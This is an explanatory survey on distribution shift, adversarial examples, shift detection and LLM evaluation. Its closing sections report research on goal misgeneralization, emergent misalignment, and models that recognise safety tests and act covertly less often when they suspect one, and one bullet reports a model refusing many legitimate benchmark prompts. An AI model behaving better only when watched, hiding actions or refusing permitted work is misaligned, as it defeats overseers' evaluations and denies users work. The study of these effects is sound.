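Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so it probably uses the same data. The adversarial perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95% confidence interval). Some of this increase may have happened because the perturbations hid useful details.

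Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments, each with about 390 people, unlimited viewing time and smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's answers changed when they were asked for the more truck-like picture instead of the more cat-like one, so they were not simply choosing the sharper image.

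| Perturbation of 2 levels | Choices in the direction of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| No influence | 50% |
| People | 52% |
| A network not used to make the perturbations | 85.3% |

The effect on people is real but tiny, and it appears only because neither answer is correct. When people were asked to name the object in a single image, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels.

These perturbations came from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that perturbations computed on robust networks could change about 90% of people's answers, although those perturbations were much larger. Researchers also disagree about more conspicuous fooling images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human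 vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) controlled for the choice of images and answers, and found that agreement fell to near chance.

A perturbation of one or two levels can therefore fairly be called "imperceptible" in the sense that people don't notice it or label the image differently, but it may still affect them in other ways. Inspecting images by eye is a poor way to find such changes.

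### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. Its significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of a false alarm when the distributions are the same, and its power is the probability of detecting a difference when there is one.

Older tests work best on a single number per example. For images, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyse a method that uses a classifier:

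1. Take equal numbers of old and new inputs, and label them "old" and "new".
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts.
3. Train a classifier on one part to tell old from new.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part.
5. Raise an alarm if the accuracy is too far above 50% to be chance.

If P and Q have the same inputs, no classifier can do better than guess, so the number of correct answers on n held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution. At a 5% significance level, the alarm threshold is about 0.5 + 0.82/√n. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the power is approximately

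Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²) )

In the digit reader's office, the share of images with a stroke rose from 45% to 65%. The best rule is to call an image new if it has a stroke, which is right 60% of the time, so ε = 0.10. The test then has 64% power with 100 held-out images, 89% with 200 and over 99% with 500. Doubling ε gives 0.20, the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) calls this doubled advantage the "classifier-detectable discrepancy". With a weaker classifier, it would underestimate the distance.

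Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many tests for shift on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class or making other changes. The best method reused the classifier already in use. They ran it on old and new images and, for each class, compared the distributions of the probability it assigned. Because this made ten comparisons, they divided the significance level by ten. The table shows how often this method detected a shift.

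| Size of the shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Across all the shifts, a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected the shift 21% of the time with 100 images and 67% with 10,000, while the best method detected it 47% and 79% of the time. When some or all of the images were adversarial, made with the fast gradient sign method, the best method detected the shift 43% of the time with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues do not offer the method as a defence, however, because an input can change without changing the outputs that the test compares.

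Detecting a shift does not mean that accuracy has fallen. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The researchers even found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, where the training 6s lean slightly to the right.

The absence of an alarm is also hard to interpret, because the samples may be too small to reveal a shift. In a simulation in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation triggered an alarm 32% of the time with 200 examples in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the test's power, meaning the probability that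 it would detect the smallest shift that matters, and ignoring the absence of an alarm if that power is below 80%.

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial shifts into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Their best test detected 80.4% of the strong shifts with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. No test was reliable when the shift changed the labels of fewer than 0.6% of the rows. A test that examined each column separately raised an alarm every time, even without a shift, because columns that work like serial numbers always differ between old and new data.

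The usual tests also assume that the examples within each sample are independent. If a hospital compares 10,000 scans of 100 earlier patients with 10,000 scans of 100 new ones, the test may indicate a shift simply because the patients are different people.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot show

A test on the inputs cannot distinguish between the digit reader's three possible shifts, although the error rate is 13.6% under one and 35.0% under another. If the labelling rule changes but the inputs do not, such a test cannot detect the change.

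The example with 10,000 weak features shows that this can happen under attack, because moving every feature by 0.06 against the label swaps the means of the two classes. Since the classes are equally common, the distribution of the inputs without their labels does not change. Nearly every prediction is now wrong, but no test on unlabelled inputs, however many there are, could detect the shift with a probability higher than its false-alarm rate.

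Adding the sturdy feature z, which the attacker cannot change, makes the attack detectable. In ordinary data, z agrees with the sign of the sum of the weak features 94.9% of the time, but after the attack they agree only 5.1% of the time. Twenty inputs would be more than enough to notice this. But the distribution of each feature on its own is unchanged, so checking the features separately would still reveal nothing. Detecting the attack by comparing z with a single weak feature would take thousands of inputs, because their rate of agreement falls only from 51.1% to 48.9%.

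Labels remove this limit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate tests for changes in the inputs and changes in the labelling rule. Pullu and colleagues compared inputs and labels together, but they had to construct the labels themselves because Trendyol's table contained no real outcomes.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

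An organization usually wants to know whether its model is making more errors, and less often whether the inputs have changed. Several methods estimate the error rate from unlabelled inputs, each using an assumption in place of the missing labels. The office with the digit reader could use any of three such methods.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the old labelled images to match the new inputs | labels for a given input | 13.6% |
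| Average the model's own confidence on the new images | accuracy at each level of confidence | 13.6% |
| Work out the new class frequencies | inputs within each class | 17.9% |

The third method solves for s, the share of 7s among the new digits. In training, 80% of 7s and 10% of 1s have a stroke, so the method takes the share of new digits with a stroke to be 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s). Setting this equal to 0.65 gives s = 0.79, which in turn gives the error rate. But if the handwriting has changed, the true error rate is 35% and all three estimates are far too low.

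Confidence is especially unreliable on adversarial examples. On MNIST digits perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, the network assigned nearly full confidence, on average, to its wrong answers, so the second method would have detected almost no problem.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) introduces another approach, the Detectron test, which trains further models to agree with the deployed model on its training data and disagree with it on the new inputs. The test raises an alarm if they disagree much more on the new inputs than they could on fresh inputs from P. If one predictor in the class is right on both old and new data, it fits the training data and is therefore one of the models the test could find. It disagrees with the deployed model wherever the deployed model is wrong, so the deployed model's error rate on the new inputs cannot exceed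 the highest disagreement that any such model can reach.

The Detectron assumes that the labelling rule is fixed, and it can work with as few as ten new examples. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improved its detection rate on heart-disease records by changing the loss used to train the rivals. Disagreement shows only that the training data do not determine the answer. If the training set contains no night images, a rival can disagree with the deployed model on every night image even if the deployed model is right. Conversely, *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its disagreement test has low power for some shifts that do raise the error rate.

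*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors and raises an alarm when the predicted errors increase. The alarms are reliable only if the second model still predicts those errors well on the new data.

A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. If somebody labels 100 randomly chosen new images and the model gets 30 wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate above 16% with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift caused it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to track the risk over time while controlling the false alarm rate.

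### A good detector implies a good classifier

A two-sample test can draw on thousands of inputs, but a system under attack may have to judge each image separately. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an altered image is not much easier than classifying it correctly, if we ignore computing time.

Suppose a model can either label an image or raise an alarm. It labels the image x correctly, and for every image within distance ε of x it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. We can turn this model into a classifier that never raises an alarm. Given an image x′, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that does not set off the alarm, and outputs the model's label for that image.

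Now let x′ be any image within ε/2 of x. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and sets off no alarm. The image it finds is within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x. That image sets off no alarm, so its label must be correct. A detector that works at distance ε can therefore be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with no additional training data.

For example, a model could raise an alarm whenever z disagrees with the sign of the sum of the weak features. The search then changes the weak features until the two agree, and the new classifier in effect outputs z, which is the robust rule.

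Tramèr applied this argument to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. It is much more likely that the tests in these papers overstated how well the detectors worked than that the papers had unknowingly come close to solving robust classification.

The argument does not prove that good detectors are impossible. The classifier it describes is impractical because nobody can search all the images within ε/2, so a fast detector might exist where a fast robust classifier does not. But any training data that suffice for the detector also suffice for the classifier, so a shortage of data that rules out the classifier also rules out the detector.

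### Refusing to answer

A model that is allowed to decline some inputs can have a guarantee even when an attacker chooses the test data freely. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension. The learner receives labelled examples from P and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any source.

A learner can be far too cautious if it takes the obvious approach of refusing every input on which two predictors that fit the training data disagree. Suppose that the correct label is +1 inside some unknown interval on a line and −1 elsewhere, and that every training example has the label −1. Any new input lies in some tiny interval that contains no training example, so one predictor that fits the data labels it +1 and another labels it −1. The learner would therefore refuse every new input.

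Goldwasser and colleagues consider the whole batch of test inputs instead. The learner first chooses a model by ERM. It then searches for another model that fits the training data but disagrees with the first on many test inputs, and refuses the inputs where the two disagree. It repeats this until no such model remains. In the example, it refuses a stretch of the line only if many test inputs fall there and no training examples do. ERM can also do this search if we give the test inputs the opposite of the first model's labels and add them to the training data with a low weight.

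If the class contains the true labelling rule, that rule is a possible rival. When the search ends, the true rule can disagree with the model on only a few accepted inputs, so the model makes few errors on them. The learner also refuses few inputs from P, because P rarely produces inputs in a region where a large training sample had none.

This guarantee covers Goodfellow's attacker, who keeps submitting one misread input. If that input makes up much of the batch, the true rule disagrees with the model on much of the batch, and the learner refuses the input. However, there is no limit on how many inputs from Q the learner refuses. With no night images in training, it might refuse every night image, which is reasonable when the training data do not determine their labels. The learner also needs a batch of inputs before it can answer, and the guarantee is weaker if no predictor in the class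 labels every input correctly.

Adam Klivans and colleagues proposed an all-or-nothing version in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023). The learner examines unlabelled inputs from Q and either rejects the whole dataset or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier has a low error rate under Q with high probability. If the distribution of inputs has not changed, the learner must accept with high probability.

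The advantage is speed. ERM is intractable for many classes, but Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, intersections of several linear classifiers, and decision trees, if the training inputs follow a normal distribution or are uniformly random strings of +1s and −1s. For a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre of normally distributed data, the training examples closely determine the boundary's direction. So only test inputs near the boundary are in doubt, and the learner can count them without knowing their labels.

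The first algorithms could reject a dataset because of a very small shift. In 2024, Surbhi Goel and colleagues gave versions that tolerate moderate shifts, along with efficient algorithms for refusing individual inputs, again for simple classes and standard training distributions. Nothing comparable exists for large neural networks on photographs. These guarantees also require that some predictor does well under both P and Q. If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, the learner will accept the data, and its classifier may mislabel every input.

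## Does the same reasoning apply to large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its first and longest training stage, pretraining, is ordinary ERM, so the iid guarantee and its limits carry over in principle. It is harder to say what P is, how far users' prompts depart from it, and how later training stages affect both.

### Predicting the next token

Pretraining cuts a huge collection of text into tokens x₁, …, xₘ. For every position, the model p assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training lowers the average logarithmic loss:

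R̂(p) = −(1/m) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This is the same cross-entropy loss that image classifiers use, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label. No one has to label the data by hand, which is why the training set can be so large.

The risk is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones under P, so a model that reaches this minimum in pretraining reproduces the errors in the text. If 30% of the documents that answer some question give the same wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 30%.

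The tokens of one document are far from independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoided this problem by treating whole documents as the independent examples. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so its bounds were better than random guessing only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, based their bounds on the number of tokens instead. For a fixed model, the difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text has mean zero, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality therefore limits the sum of these differences much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. The result is the earlier description-length bound with m tokens in place of n examples.

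| Model, rounded to 2 bits per weight | Bound on the loss, in bits per token | Bound on the error rate for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The larger model has the looser bound because its file is about ten times as big, which makes the margin roughly three times (√10) as wide.

These bounds cover less than an iid guarantee would. They limit the expected loss if we redrew the next token after each context in the dataset, but they don't apply to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounds are still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well by memorizing the tokens that appeared in the dataset.

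### What users send instead

P for a web corpus depends partly on the developer's choices, whereas P for handwritten digits describes how people write. The developer collects pages up to some date, filters out duplicates and poor text, and decides how often to sample code, books or encyclopaedia articles.

Prompts are not drawn from the distribution of web text used for pretraining. People ask about events after the collection date and paste in documents that were never public. There is also concept shift, meaning that the right output for the same input changes. On the web, an exam question is often followed by another exam question, whereas a user who types one wants the answer. Training on more web text would not remove this shift.

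When a language model writes a long answer, it predicts each token from text that is mostly its own output. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be free of errors only 37% of the time. Li (2026) proves in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* that length need not make learning harder. If a fixed rule produces every token, the number of worked solutions needed to learn to reproduce whole solutions is of the same order as the worst-case number of examples needed to learn the rule for one token, regardless of length. The theorem uses a learner other than ERM. It also assumes that the class contains the true rule and that prompts in training and in use are independent draws from the same distribution.

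### Why many new prompts are not really new

The case for expecting language models to cope with new prompts is stronger than these differences suggest. Suppose that P is a mixture of many kinds of document, and that documents of kind k make up a share πₖ of it. For any document x, P(x) is at least πₖ · Pₖ(x), where Pₖ is the distribution of documents of that kind. Taking logarithms gives

−ln P(x) ≤ −ln Pₖ(x) + ln(1/πₖ)

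The left side is the total loss of the ideal predictor for the whole corpus. It exceeds the loss of a predictor built for kind k by at most ln(1/πₖ). If one document in a million is of this kind, the extra loss is at most 13.8 nats for the entire document, or 0.014 nats per token if the document has 1,000 tokens. With logarithmic loss measured over whole documents, the shift adds at most ln B per document, whereas the density-ratio bound for shifted data multiplies the risk by B, which is a million here.

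The added loss is small because the beginning of a document reveals what kind it is, and the predictor adjusts. A language model adjusts similarly when a user puts a few solved examples in the prompt. It continues the pattern without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The office that uses the digit reader could use in-context learning to give a model labelled examples from Q, which the original learner lacked.

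The inequality holds for the ideal predictor, but a trained model only approximates that predictor, and errors on one document in a million hardly affect the average training loss. If πₖ is zero, the bound is infinite. As with CLIP's results on images, it is debatable whether success on such prompts shows robustness or only a broader training distribution P.

### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss stays the same, but the training distribution is now the distribution of the chosen examples. This stage trains the model to follow an exam question with an answer.

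Preference training changes the objective as well. People compare pairs of answers, and ERM fits a reward model r that predicts which answer they prefer. The language model, π, then learns to raise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀), with prompts x from the training set and answers y from π

The answers now come from the model itself, so their distribution moves as the weights change. The reward model's iid guarantee concerns answers like those that people compared, while training searches for whatever answers score highest, including those that the reward model overrates. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distance from the starting model π₀. Pinsker's inequality says how much protection this gives:

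TV(π, π₀) ≤ √( KL(π, π₀) / 2 )

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the reward model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, can rise by at most 0.10. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because the error cannot rise by more than 1 anyway.

For mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and the model learns to pass more of the checks. The objective is the average reward on the training tasks, which may have no example answers to imitate.

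The bounds for pretraining don't cover a model that has since been tuned for chat. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the base versions, but those bounds concern next-token prediction on general text, which is not what chat models are for. The guarantee for held-out tests still applies, because a finished model with fixed settings is a single predictor, however developers trained it. That guarantee covers only the distribution from which the evaluators drew their prompts.

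### The same problem with different numbers

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of how small changes to a problem affect a model's accuracy. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics, into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models did not truly reason.

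*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 20 of the open models. Fifty variants of one problem are not independent, so it used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Performance then changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models, even without a correction for testing 20 models at once. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. All the models had fewer than 30 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how larger models behave.

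Two studies tested stronger models. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each problem into a small program that generates new versions and computes their answers. It tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on GSM8K and on problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. Beyond-AIME is a collection at least as hard as the AIME but less widely circulated. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including o3 and GPT-5.1, on GSM-Symbolic and on its own variants, which keep the numbers and the calculation but change the story.

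| Original problems | Change | Study | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | numbers, names, wording | Cheng and colleagues | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME | the same | Cheng and colleagues | about zero |
| AIME 2025 | the same | Cheng and colleagues | about −7 points |
| AIME 2024 | the same | Cheng and colleagues | −14.2 points |
| GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Singh and colleagues | −2.4 points |
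| GSM8K | story | Singh and colleagues | −4.0 points |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of AIME 2024, and their average score fell from 84.5% to 70.3%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since the large drops occurred only on problems that were both hard and widely circulated. In some cases a model reused a step from the original solution that no longer worked with the new numbers.

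There were only 30 AIME 2024 problems, with two variants each. The published confidence intervals reflect differences between models, not between problems, so they don't account for the chance that some variants have awkward numbers that make them harder for every model. The null result on Beyond-AIME makes awkward numbers a less likely explanation for the lower accuracy on AIME 2024, because they should have lowered accuracy on Beyond-AIME too, although 11 of its 100 variants only restate the original problem.

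The 4.0-point drop warrants more caution because Singh and colleagues discarded many variants on which three other models agreed, so the remaining ones are probably harder than a random selection. They found no drop when they used the same method on a dataset released in November 2025.

Wrong answer keys can also make accuracy appear to drop. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three earlier methods of rewriting problems automatically and found that the supplied answers were right only 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the method and dataset. A perfect solver would therefore appear to lose 5 to 20 percentage points. Several small open models still lost accuracy when the answers were backed by computer-checked proofs.

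Results for other small changes are mixed:

- In a pilot with 30 logic problems, *INDUCTION* (2026) replaced every symbol with a nonsense word. GPT-5.2 solved two more problems than before and Gemini 3 two fewer.
- Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reworded and reformatted the problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger of four older or smaller models were largely unaffected, but when a question rested on an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer instead of objecting.
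- Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, wrote AIME problems backwards or in zigzags and explained how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped and Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, while the accuracy of open models fell by up to 54% on average.
- According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors cost GPT-5.4 an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode. The tests had only 100 questions per task, and typing errors can make a question harder for people too.

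A model's average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on logic problems and 72.0% on equivalent versions. It solved both versions of only 54.6% of the problems, and its answer changed on 32.9%. As with robust risk, accuracy can be far lower when a model must solve every version of a problem to get credit.

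### When the test questions were in the training data

Contamination would produce a drop like the one on AIME 2024. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the training data. The test set is then no longer independent of the model, as with the brain scans split by slice. Suppose a model solves 60% of new problems, but a quarter of the test problems were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. A larger test set with the same share of leaked problems would reduce the random error in the score, but not this 10-point bias.

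SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming ability. It consists of 500 real issues from public software projects. The model writes a change to the code, which is checked by running the project's own tests. But the issues and their solutions were public, so anyone who trained a model on public code was likely to include some of them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

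The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. Such tests make the effect of contamination worse, because when a test requires a detail that the issue never mentions, a good programmer may fail it but a model that reproduces the published solution will pass. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore reflect memory more than skill.

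Generating new problems after training restores independence if the generator's answers are right. Cheng and colleagues converted all 1,319 GSM8K test problems into programs for about $100, and experts who checked 209 new competition problems found no errors. This method works only where a program can compute the answer. Changing a problem by hand or with a model can also leave traces of the original. Singh and colleagues found variants whose numbers had been changed by mistake, which made the stored answer wrong, but models sometimes still gave that answer.

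### Goals that agree only in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a spurious goal, just as a classifier can learn a spurious feature. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on such levels could not favour one over the other. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it, just as labelled night images would help the image classifier.

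This is called goal misgeneralization: the agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it pursues a goal there that was not intended. It is a form of underspecification, but a competent agent can do more damage than a confused one. It can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah et al., 2022) gives an example with the language model Gopher. The prompt contained sums with two unknowns, and in each the assistant asked for both values before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" The examples fitted "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first" equally well.

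Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs very different from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have learned something broader than how to write it. This has the same structure as goal misgeneralization, though it is not a pure case because the training behaviour was itself bad. The examples fitted both a narrow habit and a general disposition, and further coding examples could not have shown which one the model had learned.

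### Tests that the model can recognise

Developers use safety tests to check whether a model tends to deceive people or break rules, often by placing it in an invented situation where it could do so. The held-out guarantee covers only situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. It extends to real use only if the model behaves the same way there, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use might not.

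Suppose that a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves with probability b whenever it sees no sign of a test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

(1 − r) · b

If a model recognises a test with probability r and misbehaves with probability b only when it doesn't, its misbehaviour rate in tests is (1 − r) · b. With r = 0.95 and b = 10%, that rate is 0.5%. If evaluators run 10,000 independent tests and see no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%, but without knowing r, they learn almost nothing about b. The total variation bound leads to the same conclusion. If the model can tell tests from real use with 95% accuracy, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.90, so the bound allows misbehaviour to be 90 percentage points more frequent in use than in tests.

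Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Across varied tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation might be a test, and these became more common after the training. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and less frequent when they strengthened them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

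A model's written reasoning only partly measures r, because the model's behaviour may depend on signs of a test that the reasoning never mentions. Evaluators can bring the two distributions closer by drawing test prompts at random from real conversations. But the situations that matter most for safety may be too rare to appear in such a sample, so evaluators have to invent them.
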